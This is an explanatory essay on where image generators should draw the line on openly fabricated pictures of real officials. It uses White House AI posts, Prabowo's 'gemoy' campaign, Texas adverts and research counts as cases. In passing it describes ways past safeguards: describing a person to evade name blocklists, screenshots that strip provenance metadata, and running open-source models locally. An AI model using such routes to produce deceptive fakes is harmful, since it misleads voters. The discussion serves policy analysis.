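# Where image generators should draw the line on openly fabricated pictures of real officials

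## What an openly fabricated picture of an official is, and who can stop one

An image generator is a program that turns a written prompt into a new picture. OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Midjourney run the best-known ones, and people use them to show presidents as popes, ministers as farm animals and party leaders as warriors. Many of these pictures are *openly fabricated images*, which are synthetic pictures of real people that their makers do not try to pass off as records of real events. A *deceptive fake* is a synthetic or altered picture that somebody presents so that viewers will believe it records a real event. Hardly anyone argues that a developer should help with deceptive fakes. Openly fabricated images are harder to judge, because cartoonists have put rulers into invented scenes for centuries, yet a picture that nobody believes may still flatter, degrade or persuade.

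"Deepfake", the usual word for AI pictures of politicians, hides this difference. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) found journalists and researchers using it for images of people made without their consent, any believable AI depiction, any AI picture of a person, and everything that generative AI produces. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025), a review of published definitions, applies the code "Deceptive" even to an account of "synthetic performances" with swapped faces that doesn't mention deceit. It works better to ask separately whether the maker intends to deceive, whether a viewer could mistake the picture for a photograph of a real event, and whether it praises or attacks its subject.

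### Intention, resemblance and praise

To pass for a photograph of a real event, a picture needs both a photographic finish and a believable scene. *Photorealistic* refers only to the finish. The viral "Shrimp Jesus" AI pictures, which merge Christ with shellfish, are photorealistic but absurd. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland under 13 hashtags, including #trump and #pope. More than 80% of the AI content they found was photorealistic, which they think makes it more deceptive. That is a fair point about plausible scenes, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how many of the scenes were believable.

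Four pictures show how the answers combine.

| Picture | Does the maker mean to deceive? | Could it pass for a photograph of a real event? | Praise or attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president in papal robes, photorealistic | Usually not | It has the finish, but most viewers know he is not the pope | Praise from a supporter, mockery from a critic |
| A minister drawn as a donkey | No | No | Attack |
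| A senator in handcuffs, photorealistic | Depends on how the maker posts it | Yes | Attack |
| A leader as a muscular soldier, photorealistic | Usually not | Partly: a viewer may doubt the muscles and still believe in the military service | Praise |

The soldier picture is a *glorifying image*, a fabricated picture that makes an official look heroic, holy, powerful or loved. The donkey picture is *satire*, expression that criticises or mocks its target through exaggeration, irony or absurdity (parody does so by imitation). The picture of the president in papal robes can be either, depending on who posts it. The White House has posted AI pictures of both Donald Trump and his opponents.

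The picture of the senator in handcuffs is the hardest case. It is openly fabricated if the caption is "what he deserves", but the same file is a deceptive fake if the caption is "breaking news". A social media platform sees the caption, but a generator handles the request before one exists. The generator's developer can judge how realistic the picture will look and how it treats the senator, but has to guess the user's intention unless the prompt reveals it.

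### Soft fakes, auth fakes, deep roasts and deepfakes

Daepp and colleagues used real cases to classify AI depictions of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the depiction was promotional or derogatory. They interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. The interviewees were fact-checkers, journalists and officials in both places, as well as influencers and political consultants in India who make these depictions.

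*Soft fakes* are promotional depictions that are obviously AI-made, such as humorous or flattering pictures, songs and videos. Indian influencers, for example, gave Prime Minister Narendra Modi religious iconography or a hypermasculine body. *Deep roasts* are also obviously AI-made, but they are derogatory. One video put two opposition leaders' faces into a Bollywood scene where the characters bemoan their failures. *Auth fakes* are promotional depictions that the candidate has authorised and that hide the use of AI, typically a speech dubbed into languages the candidate does not speak. *Deepfakes*, in this narrow sense, are derogatory depictions that hide the use of AI, such as a speech altered to include a scandalous statement. People in both places had expected mostly deepfakes of this kind, but saw comparatively few.

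The Indian creators were open for practical reasons. An undisclosed fake could bring a defamation charge or ruin a valuable account, and they saw no disadvantage in openness. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team had deliberately made one picture of a candidate "more cartoony" because "the people who understand that narrative do not care whether the image is real." He was judging his own product, and creators talking to researchers have good reason to stress their honesty. Still, his account is a good reason not to assume that a picture loses its effect once everybody knows it is fake.

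The taxonomy leaves out deceptive pictures that glorify a leader without the leader's authorisation. Suppose a supporter makes a photorealistic picture of a leader carrying a child out of a flood and posts it as news without disclosing the use of AI. The picture is not an auth fake, because the leader never authorised it, and it is not a deepfake, because it is not derogatory. An image generator developer who screens only for attacks would let it through.

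### Officials, candidates and private people

An official is anyone who holds public office, by election or appointment, such as a president, minister, legislator, judge or mayor. Officials have power over other people, which is the main reason for letting the public mock them, and they usually have a press office that can deny a fake within the hour. Candidates seek that power, and some, such as a president running for re-election, already have it. A fake of a candidate that appears just before a vote leaves little time for a response. Daepp and colleagues found that the deepfakes that did appear were clustered in such periods, for instance during pre-election media blackouts. Taiwan has made it a crime to share deepfakes of candidates. Private people neither hold nor seek office. The public gains almost nothing from fabricated pictures of them, and they have few ways to respond.

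Developers often use a looser category, "public figure". OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for an earlier image generator, uses the term without defining it. Its examples are Kim Jong-un, the basketball player LeBron James and Nelson Mandela, who had been dead for almost ten years. A rule that covers all public figures gives a dictator the same protection as an athlete.

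### From the prompt to somebody else's screen

Suppose a user asks for a photorealistic picture of the sitting president in papal robes. There are six control points between that request and a stranger seeing the picture: the written policy, the check on the request, the rewriting of the request, the check on the finished picture, the provenance data in the file, and the platform that displays it.

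The developer's written policy determines what the later steps should enforce. It may call for *refusal*, where the generator declines to make the picture, or *stylisation*, where it makes a drawing or cartoon instead of a photorealistic image. It may also offer an *opt-out*, where the generator depicts a person unless that person asks the provider to block it. Loose wording in the policy affects every later step. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists "religious satire" and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things to guard against. On a plain reading, that wording could cover a picture of the president in papal robes whether the user means to honour him or to laugh at him.

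Software then checks the request before the image is generated. DALL·E 3 used blocklists of names and classifiers (programs that sort text or pictures into allowed and forbidden). OpenAI now uses a language model to compare the request with the policy. Names are easy to catch, but users can easily avoid them by describing the person instead. OpenAI reported that testers of DALL·E 3 got pictures of well-known people this way.

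A developer can also rewrite a request instead of refusing it. ChatGPT, which passed users' requests on to DALL·E 3, removed the names of public figures, so that Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii became "a political leader" on a beach in Hawaii. The Decoder, a technology news site, published the instructions, which told ChatGPT to replace "president" with "politician" and "Pope" with "religious figure", even when the user misspelled a name, as in "Barake Obema". The president in papal robes would have become something like a politician dressed as a religious figure, which would depict no one in particular and so would not be satire. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew the famous person even from the vaguer wording. Microsoft applied similar rewriting by default to DALL·E 3 on its cloud service, but returned the new wording to developers using the service, so they at least could see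 the change.

More recent systems do some of this inside the model. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture. The company tested it with prompts it had written to provoke violations. Before any blocking, 6.7% of the pictures made in thinking mode broke its policy, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

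After the drawing, another model inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. In the same test, the ordinary mode produced 685 pictures that broke the policy. The check on the request would have caught 77.2% of them, the check on the picture 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%, leaving 27. Those prompts covered violence, sex and much else. OpenAI reports that 0.35% of political prompts got a forbidden picture past every check in the main version of Images 2.5. The company graded these tests against its own policy, and they measure only how well the checks stop forbidden pictures. Neither card reports how often the checks block political satire that the policy permits, and a developer who wants to allow openly fabricated images needs that number just as much.

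### Metadata, watermarks and labels

If the picture gets through, the developer can mark it. *Provenance data* is machine-readable information on how a file was made, and it comes in two main forms. One is signed metadata under an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. The generator attaches a manifest, a list of statements about the file such as when it was made, with which tool, and whether AI made it. The manifest includes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's content, and the generator signs the whole manifest with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that neither the picture nor the manifest has changed since. But the manifest is stored alongside the picture and can get lost. Screenshots leave it out, and so do many uploads and format conversions, as OpenAI explains in *Advancing content provenance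 for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

An invisible watermark is embedded in an image's pixels. In Google DeepMind's version, SynthID, an encoder slightly alters the picture after the generator has made it, and a matching decoder later checks for the pattern. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) reported in *SynthID-Image* that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make removal and forgery difficult and expensive. The mark should survive ordinary compression and simple edits, though it holds less information than a manifest. OpenAI now puts both C2PA metadata and SynthID into its images, so the watermark can still identify a picture that has lost its manifest.

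Neither mark is visible to a person scrolling past. A *label* is a notice that viewers can see. OpenAI says its tools add a visible watermark only if the user asks for one. Daepp and colleagues would make visible marks the default. They concede that anyone determined can remove one, but they expect many creators to leave it in place, and they point out that removing it is a sign of deceptive intent. That sign is useful because the developer cannot see the user's intention at the time of the request. A hidden mark can show that a machine made the president's papal portrait, but not whether the person who posted it was joking.

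Turning hidden marks into labels is mostly the platforms' job, and they do it unevenly. In early 2026, the publication Indicator ran an *audit*, a test by outsiders with a fixed set of cases. It posted more than 200 AI images and videos, all made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram did better than in Indicator's October 2025 audit, when the five together labelled 169 of 516 posts. Part of the problem is incompatibility. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta's generator writes its AI mark into a metadata field that Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently do not.

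Platforms are also changing their rules to encourage labelling, and laws in the European Union and California push in the same direction. Meta used to require no label on still images. On 2 December 2026 it announced that it would reduce the reach of unlabelled realistic AI content on Facebook and Instagram, Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*. Obviously unreal content is exempt, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. The handcuffs picture therefore needs a label, while the donkey picture is exempt. The papal robes picture could go either way, because it looks realistic but shows an event that plainly never happened. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X has been testing software that automatically detects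 and tags AI posts.

These controls affect some people much more than others. The developer's checks stop the casual user who types a request into ChatGPT. Technologists in India told Daepp and colleagues that they avoided such checks by running open-source models on their own machines, where no company screens the request or inspects the result. Campaigns also got around the platforms by paying influencers and content farms to post for them, or by sending material straight to voters over encrypted messaging apps.

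## The White House's AI pictures of Donald Trump and his opponents

The second Trump administration is the first to make AI pictures part of the White House's everyday communication. *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025), written for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, found 36 posts that used AI on Donald Trump's account on Truth Social, his social network, between his inauguration in January 2025 and late October. Of these, 21 promoted him or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three pushed a policy message. The White House's X account, which has the site's grey check mark for governments, carried at least 14. Some pictures come from supporters and others from government staff, but it is often unclear who made them. Trump has sometimes said that he had no hand in them.

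### Kings, popes and opponents in 2025

On 19 February 2025 Trump likened himself to a king on Truth Social. Less than an hour later the White House account on X posted an imitation *Time* magazine cover showing him in a crown, with the headline "Long Live the King". The picture of Trump in papal robes followed on 2 May, less than two weeks after the death of Pope Francis. Trump's account posted it and the White House account reposted it. Trump told reporters that somebody else had made it "in fun", and that the people complaining couldn't take a joke. He answered "Have to have a little fun, don't you?" when a reporter asked whether the picture cheapened the official account.

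Nobody who knows who Trump is would take either picture for a record of a real event. Rodriguez-Feo Vileira (2025), in *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him*, called such portraits "self-evident in their fictitiousness". The same is true of the White House's pictures of Trump as a Jedi and, on 10 July, as Superman. The next day the White House defended such posts in general, writing on X, "Nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post banger memes." On 20 July it added that "the memes will continue."

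Also on 20 July, Trump's account posted an AI video of law enforcement agents dragging and handcuffing Barack Obama while Trump looks on, smiling. Arrests do happen, so this scene is more believable than a coronation. Obama's fame protects viewers from being fooled, because the arrest of a former president would be major news worldwide. Trump's account also posted a picture of Senator Adam Schiff in handcuffs. Schiff is much less famous, so a viewer who saw the picture without context could well believe it.

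The most widely shared AI post of that period was a 29 September video of two Democratic leaders, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, set to mariachi music. It had 19,400 reshares on Truth Social. In the video, Jeffries wears a sombrero and a false moustache, and Schumer says that nobody likes Democrats. On 18 October, Trump's account posted a video in which he wears a crown, flies a jet and dumps excrement on people protesting against him. Two days later, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, defended the jet video, saying, "He is using satire to make a point." Neither video could be mistaken for real footage, and the jet video is satire at least in the sense that it mocks its targets by exaggeration.

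One post from September 2025 fits the pattern less well. Trump's account shared, then later deleted, a fake Fox News segment in which he promoted "medbeds", beds that cure diseases according to a conspiracy theory. It is normal for a president to announce a health programme on television, so only the medbeds gave the segment away, and people who already believed in them were the most likely to be fooled. When a reporter asked what Trump had meant by the post, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that he "likes to share memes". She was applying the word "memes" to a believable fake almost four months before the White House used it to defend an altered photograph of an arrest.

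### The altered arrest photograph of January 2026

On the morning of 22 January 2026, the account of Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong under arrest, with a neutral expression. Levy Armstrong was a civil rights lawyer who had taken part in a protest against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) at a church in Minnesota. Later that day, the White House account on X posted what looked like the same photograph, but with tears running down her face. Blavity reported that the second picture also made her look darker. The caption called her a "far-left agitator" arrested for "orchestrating church riots".

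Any viewer could mistake this picture for an unaltered photograph, because nearly all of it was real, including the arrest, the place and the officer. The White House added no watermark or other sign of the change, and NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, noted that the alteration was apparent only when compared with the earlier version. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, told The Intercept (2026) that she was "calm, rational, and dignified." Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day.

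When journalists asked whether the image was altered, the White House sent them a post by Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director. LBC's *White House posts digitally altered picture of woman arrested after ICE protest* quotes the post, in which Dorr accused the critics of defending "perpetrators of heinous crimes" and wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." He did not deny the alteration or claim that the tears were real.

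The White House had already posted a similar picture in 2025, after Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked Trump's financial support for Argentina's president. It showed her weeping in the costume that Madonna wore in the film *Evita*. The costume made it clear that the tears were invented. Dorr used the same word for the arrest photograph, although nothing in it showed that the tears were fake.

The Associated Press asked several researchers about the picture for a story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump's use of AI images pushes new boundaries, further eroding public trust* (2026). David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell University, thought that calling the picture a "meme" was an attempt to pass it off as a joke like the earlier cartoons, presumably to shield the White House from criticism for posting manipulated media. He found the purpose of the altered photograph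 "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons. Michael Spikes, who studies news literacy at Northwestern University, objected that a government has a responsibility to give accurate information and that such pictures erode trust in it. Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA feared that other powerful people would take the White House's example as permission to post unlabelled fakes.

Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, gave the best defence in the story. He said people who spend their lives online "will see it and instantly recognize it as a meme". Their grandparents may not, he said, but they will ask their children about it because it looks real. He thinks an angry reaction is even better because it helps the picture spread. Henry may be right about how his side's most online supporters read the post. But he concedes Rand's point, because his defence relies on some viewers thinking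 the picture is real, and grandparents who don't ask anyone will go on believing that Levy Armstrong wept.

Nobody has established which program made the change. The Intercept checked the picture for SynthID, Google's watermark. The first check indicated that somebody had used Google's AI tools on it, but later checks gave different results. According to Blavity, The New York Times gave the original photograph to Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and got nearly identical pictures from both. For developers, the more useful finding is that in January 2026 two leading generators would add tears to a photograph of a real woman under arrest. The test doesn't show that either one made the White House's version.

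### Fantasy and alteration side by side

Trump's account kept posting fantasies after January. In February it posted a racist video of Barack and Michelle Obama as primates, which Trump deleted after a backlash. On 12 April it posted a picture of him in biblical robes, laying glowing hands on a sick man. Camino Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Trump posts and then deletes Jesus-like AI image of himself* that he deleted it the next day and said he had thought it showed him "as a doctor". In June he posted an altered picture of Obama's presidential library in a wasteland with a bag of garbage on top. It could have confused somebody who had never seen the building, but its caption placed the scene "ten years from now" (CP24, 2026).

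Over the Labor Day weekend, Trump and the White House posted an unusually large number of AI pictures and videos. *With AI memes, Trump promotes mythical version of himself* (Boak, 2026) describes Trump building a border wall with a superhero's magic ring, and Trump in an American hockey uniform looming over the Canadian prime minister, who cowers on the ice. Dorr had recently posted, "The memes will continue. The winning will continue." The word "memes" was accurate here, because no one could mistake either scene for news.

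Over the same months the accounts also posted pictures of things that could easily have been true. In the first half of 2026, Trump posted two photographs of the Reflecting Pool in Washington, one labelled with Obama's name and one with his own, and the water in his was much bluer. The Daily Beast noticed that both had the same clouds and the same people walking past, so somebody had recoloured one photograph. On 29 June the White House posted a picture of a golden eagle on a White House balcony and called it a gift from Trump for the building's "250th Birthday Year". Henderson (2026) reports in *Metadata reveals Trump post about 'golden gift' to US* that the file's metadata showed the picture was AI-made, but most people who saw it on X would never have checked.

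The picture with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, went further, because it altered a scene from a diplomatic event. Trump met Xi at an airbase in Maryland on 23 September 2026. The next day, Trump's Truth Social account posted a picture of the two men on the tarmac, with Trump saluting as a bomber flies over. Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, put it beside the press photographs, in which Trump grimaces instead. One of the gloves Trump wore is missing from the posted picture, and Xi's face and the aircraft also differ.

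The woman behind Trump also has a different face and different clothes in his version. Madsen reports that the real woman was Monica Crowley, the American chief of protocol. Photo analysts concluded that somebody had replaced an official with Natalie Harp, a close aide to Trump, according to gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026). The two first ladies, who were at the event, are missing from the picture, though somebody may simply have cropped them out, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*. It isn't known who made the changes, or whether they used a generator or ordinary editing software.

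Viewers had good reason to take this picture for a record of the meeting, which had happened the day before. They would find the differences only by comparing it with press photographs. This time the White House didn't call the picture a meme. Neither the White House nor Trump had commented by the evening of 25 September.

By 15 October Trump's account had posted photographs of restoration work at the White House, including before-and-after pictures of a column. Reddit users noticed that the "restored" column has a different number of steps on each side, and that neither number matches the "before" picture. Google's detection tool returned the result "made or edited with OpenAI", according to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026). OpenAI now puts Google's watermark into its images, so this result is the best evidence in the series that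 a particular generator was used, though it doesn't show how much of the picture OpenAI's tool changed.

Trump posted a pair of photographs of the restored columns and wrote that the work "turned out beautifully", Mediaite's *Trump Brags About White House Restoration* reported. Again, a viewer would naturally read the pair as a record. A generator would have had little reason to refuse this edit. The pair doesn't depict a person, so a rule about real people would never apply, and architects ask for pictures of restored columns all the time. The deception came from posting the result as a photograph of finished work.

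### Are glorifying pictures harmless if nobody believes them?

Defenders of the pictures rightly point out that no sane viewer thinks Trump became pope. Politicians also used flattering inventions long before AI. Rodriguez-Feo Vileira recalls that William Henry Harrison won the presidency in 1840 with the help of a log cabin and hard cider, symbols that presented him as a man of the people. Joe Biden's White House embraced a meme of him with lasers for eyes while the public worried about his age. Such pictures can also put off the people they are meant to please. One supporter commented under the pope picture that they had voted for Trump, "but this is weird and creepy".

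Opinion polls also seem to help the defenders, but they can't show whether the pictures did nothing or kept Trump's support from falling further. Boak reports that 33% of American adults approved of his performance in July 2026, and that the share who strongly approved had fallen from 22% early in the term to 15%. But petrol prices had risen by nearly 30% in a year and the country was fighting an unpopular war with Iran, both of which may have lowered his approval. Kevin Madden, a Republican strategist, thought the pictures could energise Trump's base but wouldn't win over voters worried about the cost of living.

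The argument overlooks that a picture can mislead people about more than the scene it shows. Nobody believed Jeffries's sombrero was real, but the video presented a false claim, that Democrats had shut down the government to give illegal immigrants free healthcare. A viewer could laugh at the sombrero and still believe the claim. The Superman picture came out while people on social media were speculating about Trump's health, according to The Standard's *Trump deepfakes glorify himself, trash rivals*. Though obviously fake, it could still leave viewers with the impression that he was vigorous.

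Henry Ajder, an expert on AI fakes, told Rodriguez-Feo Vileira that people who know a picture is fake may still see in it "their truth about what the world is like". Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, saw something similar among Trump's opponents, telling the Associated Press that some people who oppose ICE may watch fabricated videos of citizens standing up to its officers as "fan fiction". Trump was posting about 20 times a day in 2026, and Todd Belt of George Washington University thought he was "flooding the information environment" with pictures that make him look "large and in charge", according to AFP's *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* (2026). These are informed opinions and none of the three measured an effect, but they are enough to show that knowing a picture is fake doesn't settle whether it affects the viewer.

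The defence that glorifying pictures are harmless fantasy applies only to pictures that people don't believe. The picture of the salute beside Xi flatters Trump as the one of him in papal robes does, but it is entirely believable. A developer who exempted all glorifying pictures on those grounds would exempt it too.

### Does it matter that the speaker is a government?

Officials keep the right to joke after taking office. Trump's opponents can answer him, and some of them post AI pictures of their own. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame told the news agency AFP that edited images of this kind are "commonplace in partisan politics", and he criticised their official use for a "lack of decorum", according to The Sun Malaysia. People who see a picture on the White House account at least know who posted it, which they wouldn't with an anonymous troll's post, and voters can punish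 a president whose jokes they dislike.

These points are strong for the pictures of Trump as a king and as the pope, since an official account can't make anyone believe that he is the pope. The account's authority matters when a picture could pass for a record of a real event, and most of all when people expect that record to come from the government, as they do with photographs of an arrest. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argued that many people would take Levy Armstrong's tears as accurate because a verified account at the highest level of government had posted them. If a stranger had posted the same picture, a careful viewer could have checked it against the government's version, but in this case the government had published both versions.

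A government that posts altered photographs also makes its genuine ones easier to doubt. Trump has shown how he can use that doubt. In September 2025 a video circulated of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. A White House official told *Time* magazine that it showed a contractor doing maintenance, but Trump then told reporters it was probably AI. "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI," he said at the same press conference.

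The government's power over the people it depicts matters even when a picture fools nobody. When the White House posts cartoons of immigrants under arrest, it is mocking people the government can arrest. Index on Censorship's *Memes* (2025) argues that the administration's AI pictures often intimidate people and so affect free expression. Levy Armstrong was facing charges from the same government that showed her weeping. Warren, a senator with a press office and a vote in Congress, could dismiss the *Evita* picture far more easily.

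A government's use of openly fabricated pictures differs from a citizen's, but a developer can act on only part of the difference. X can tell when a post comes from a government account. The developer of an image generator has only the prompt and perhaps an uploaded photograph, and usually can't tell whether the user works for the White House. But the developer can detect a request to add tears to an uploaded photograph of a real person under arrest. A rule against that edit would bind White House staff and everyone else, and people could still make pictures of Trump as a king or the pope.

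## Flattering and mocking fakes in election campaigns

Candidates try to win votes with the same kinds of pictures that the White House makes. In Indonesia, a candidate's campaign displayed a flattering cartoon of him across the country. In Texas, a candidate posted an animation that mocked his rival. Neither looked like a photograph, so any effect on voters didn't depend on people mistaking it for real.

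### Prabowo Subianto as a cuddly cartoon

Before Indonesia's presidential election of 14 February 2024, a cartoon of Prabowo Subianto with big eyes and chubby cheeks appeared on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers. Prabowo, then 72, was the defence minister and a former special forces commander who had twice run for president as a fiery nationalist and lost. The cartoon Prabowo made Korean-style finger hearts and cradled his cat, Bobby. His new catchphrase was *gemoy*, slang for cute and cuddly. Posts tagged #Prabowo, many of which showed the cartoon, had about 19 billion views on TikTok, according to Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024).

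The cartoon was made with Midjourney, whose guidelines barred political campaigning. Lusi Yulistia and her husband took a commission for Midjourney art of Prabowo and his running mate. She told Reuters that she only used it "to change the character of the original photo into a certain theme". That stylised look was what the campaign wanted, and a request for it need not mention an election.

The campaign's volunteer arm launched an AI platform in December 2023 for 15,000 "cyber troop" volunteers to track online sentiment and share AI art. A campaign app put supporters into invented scenes, such as a jungle trek beside Prabowo. The platform's coordinator said it used OpenAI technology. OpenAI, which banned campaign uses, said its initial review had found "no evidence" that its tools were used in the election.

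The campaign wanted to reach young people who were tired of politics. An official quoted in Tapsell's *The great rebrand* said voters had had enough of "attacks and accusations" and called the gemoy style an oasis. About half of Indonesia's 205 million voters were under 40, and millions of them were born after the army dismissed Prabowo in the late 1990s.

Critics said the cartoon hid the reason for that dismissal. According to the Taiwanese news site The Reporter, a military ethics council found Prabowo guilty of ordering the kidnapping and torture of 23 democracy activists, and he admitted it but blamed his superiors. Reuters reports that he has always denied the abuse allegations. Tapsell calls the campaign "toxic positivity", meaning cheerfulness so constant that criticism sounds like slander. Prabowo gave one interview to a foreign outlet during the campaign, was the only candidate who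 didn't answer Human Rights Watch's questionnaire, and broke into his gemoy dance when debates became heated.

Most of those tactics didn't need AI, and Prabowo's past was publicly known. His rival Ganjar Pranowo asked about human rights violations in the first debate, and Prabowo became visibly upset, according to Indonesia at Melbourne's *Prabowo Subianto*. The cartoon couldn't hide his record from anyone who looked for it, but it could give people a more pleasant image of him.

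Polls can't show how much the gemoy ("cute") campaign helped Prabowo, because his clear lead opened up after he had both adopted that image and taken the son of the popular president, Joko Widodo, as his running mate. In surveys a month before the vote, 60% of Indonesians had heard of the gemoy campaign, and over 70% of those liked it. A 19-year-old shopkeeper, Fika Juliana Putri, told Reuters that she would vote for Prabowo because he was gemoy: "That's the main reason." But Tapsell considers Widodo's support the most important factor. By one estimate, Prabowo also spent up to 30 times as much as his rivals.

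Prabowo Subianto soon dropped his cuddly image in office and sent his ministers, in uniform, to a military boot camp. Amnesty International's *Indonesia* (2026) accuses the authorities and their supporters of labelling protesters and journalists "foreign agents".

The same election also produced flattering fakes that were meant to be believed. A viral AI video showed Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic, which would have raised his standing with Muslim voters, according to Fulcrum's *Election integrity in the age of artificial intelligence*. The video had no label, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Could TikTok hoaxes tip upcoming South Asian elections?* noted.

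### What campaigns made in India and Taiwan

Indian candidates commissioned some of the fakes of themselves. The auth fakes that Daepp and colleagues found included dubbed speeches and holy-day greetings in the candidate's cloned voice. The candidate's consent settles any complaint the candidate might have, but a voter who hears a greeting in her own language may still think the candidate recorded it. When an influencer made a soft fake by putting Narendra Modi's likeness onto a dancing rapper, few viewers would have been fooled, whether or not Modi had agreed. A developer that relied on consent alone would therefore allow the greetings, even though they are more misleading than the Modi fake.

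Several of the Indian creators had become cautious after a scandal. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded an AI media company, stopped making such content when a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna was widely reported and the prime minister spoke of a ban. He later signed a transparency pledge with other technologists and put a visible watermark on his work. Indian fact-checkers also saw use of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, fall when the company began charging a dollar a month. Daepp and colleagues attribute the drop to the payment details, which tied each clone to an identifiable person, since the price would deter hardly anyone. If they are right, identifying customers can deter deception that no check on the request would catch.

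The interviewees in Taiwan had seen some mockery, such as a TikTok filter that turned the user's face into an angry, scolding presidential candidate. They had also seen a deceptive fake in which an American member of Congress appeared to support a Taiwanese party. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, knew it was false because a real statement of support would have caused an international outcry.

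They worried most about volume. After a mistranslated government alert reported a missile instead of a satellite, social media filled with AI-written variations on the same message. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared such campaigns to an attack that overloads a website. An image generator's rules on depicting politicians don't affect that problem.

The team didn't interview ordinary voters in either place, so its claim that obvious fakes persuade people still rests on the creators' word.

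### John Cornyn's dance with Jasmine Crockett

In mid-January 2026, Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, posted an advert against Senator John Cornyn, his opponent in the Republican Senate primary. It shows an AI-made Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton explained in his post that the joke refers to Cornyn calling Crockett his "dance partner" and Crockett calling him her "best partner" in the Senate. The Texas Tribune (2026) wrote that the advert "clearly looks like animation", with unnatural movements and faceless people in the background. A disclaimer about AI appears at the end of the advert.

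Crockett's campaign mentioned that the advert was AI-generated but complained about its message that working with the other party is a betrayal. Both sides therefore treated the dance as a metaphor.

Some viewers may have believed the fake was real. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that "lots of people mistake parody for actual content" because they are busy and scrolling quickly. She added that the makers are too often happy to be taken literally. Fact-checkers mostly meet people who were fooled, so her experience shows that the mistake happens but not how often. Still, her point reveals a weakness in Paxton's disclaimer, which comes at the end, so people who scroll on after three seconds never see it.

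A viewer who took the dance literally would end up with a silly belief about a party. Believing an advert by Kat Wall, a Republican running for the Texas House, could do more damage. Her video gives her opponent, Angelia Orr, a cloned voice and shows Orr beside AI versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. Orr's clothes and surroundings closely resemble those in a real interview from four years earlier, and the notice that the advert is a parody comes at the very end.

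The Texas candidates often disclosed the least about the images most likely to mislead viewers. Crockett shared a cartoonish video of herself and Donald Trump as babies, and the YouTube version carried a label for synthetic content. Her advert of 8 February ended with her standing in a huge crowd of supporters. Google's Gemini attributed that picture to Google's AI, but her campaign answered critics by praising the "real craft" in the advert and never said whether it had used AI. Viewers can easily tell that a talking baby is fake, but a large crowd is believable and suggests real support. Texas had no law requiring a notice on either. A disclosure bill passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate.

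### Four counts of AI images in politics

Journalists pick out striking cases, so they are a poor guide to what is typical. Four research teams have counted more systematically.

In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to look for AI-generated images among about 2.5 million taken from posts about the American election between July and September 2024. It classified 12.33% of those it could judge as AI-generated. About a tenth of the people sharing images accounted for 80% of the AI-generated ones. GPT-4o had done well in a trial on 2,400 images, but half of those were AI-generated, whereas most election images are real, which gives a detector many more chances to flag a real image by mistake. If it wrongly flagged just 3% of real images, the errors would make up about a fifth of the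 12.33%.

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, examined 187,778 image posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit from the week of the vote. They use "deepfake" for any AI-generated image. Their own detector flagged 5.9% of the posts. The true figure is probably a little higher, because in a hand-checked sample the detector missed about a fifth of the fakes but recognised 99.2% of the real images. A second model sorted the flagged posts by apparent intent into seven categories: benign, non-political, defamatory, conspiratorial, propaganda, fabricated and hate. Just under half (49.4%) were benign or non-political, though Livernoche and colleagues call this "most". Many of the non-political posts were simple logo edits.

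Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) gathered material from 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025 for *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. Their detector, GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images, nearly all of them from X. They manually checked 505 posts with flagged images and found no disclosure from either the candidate or the platform.

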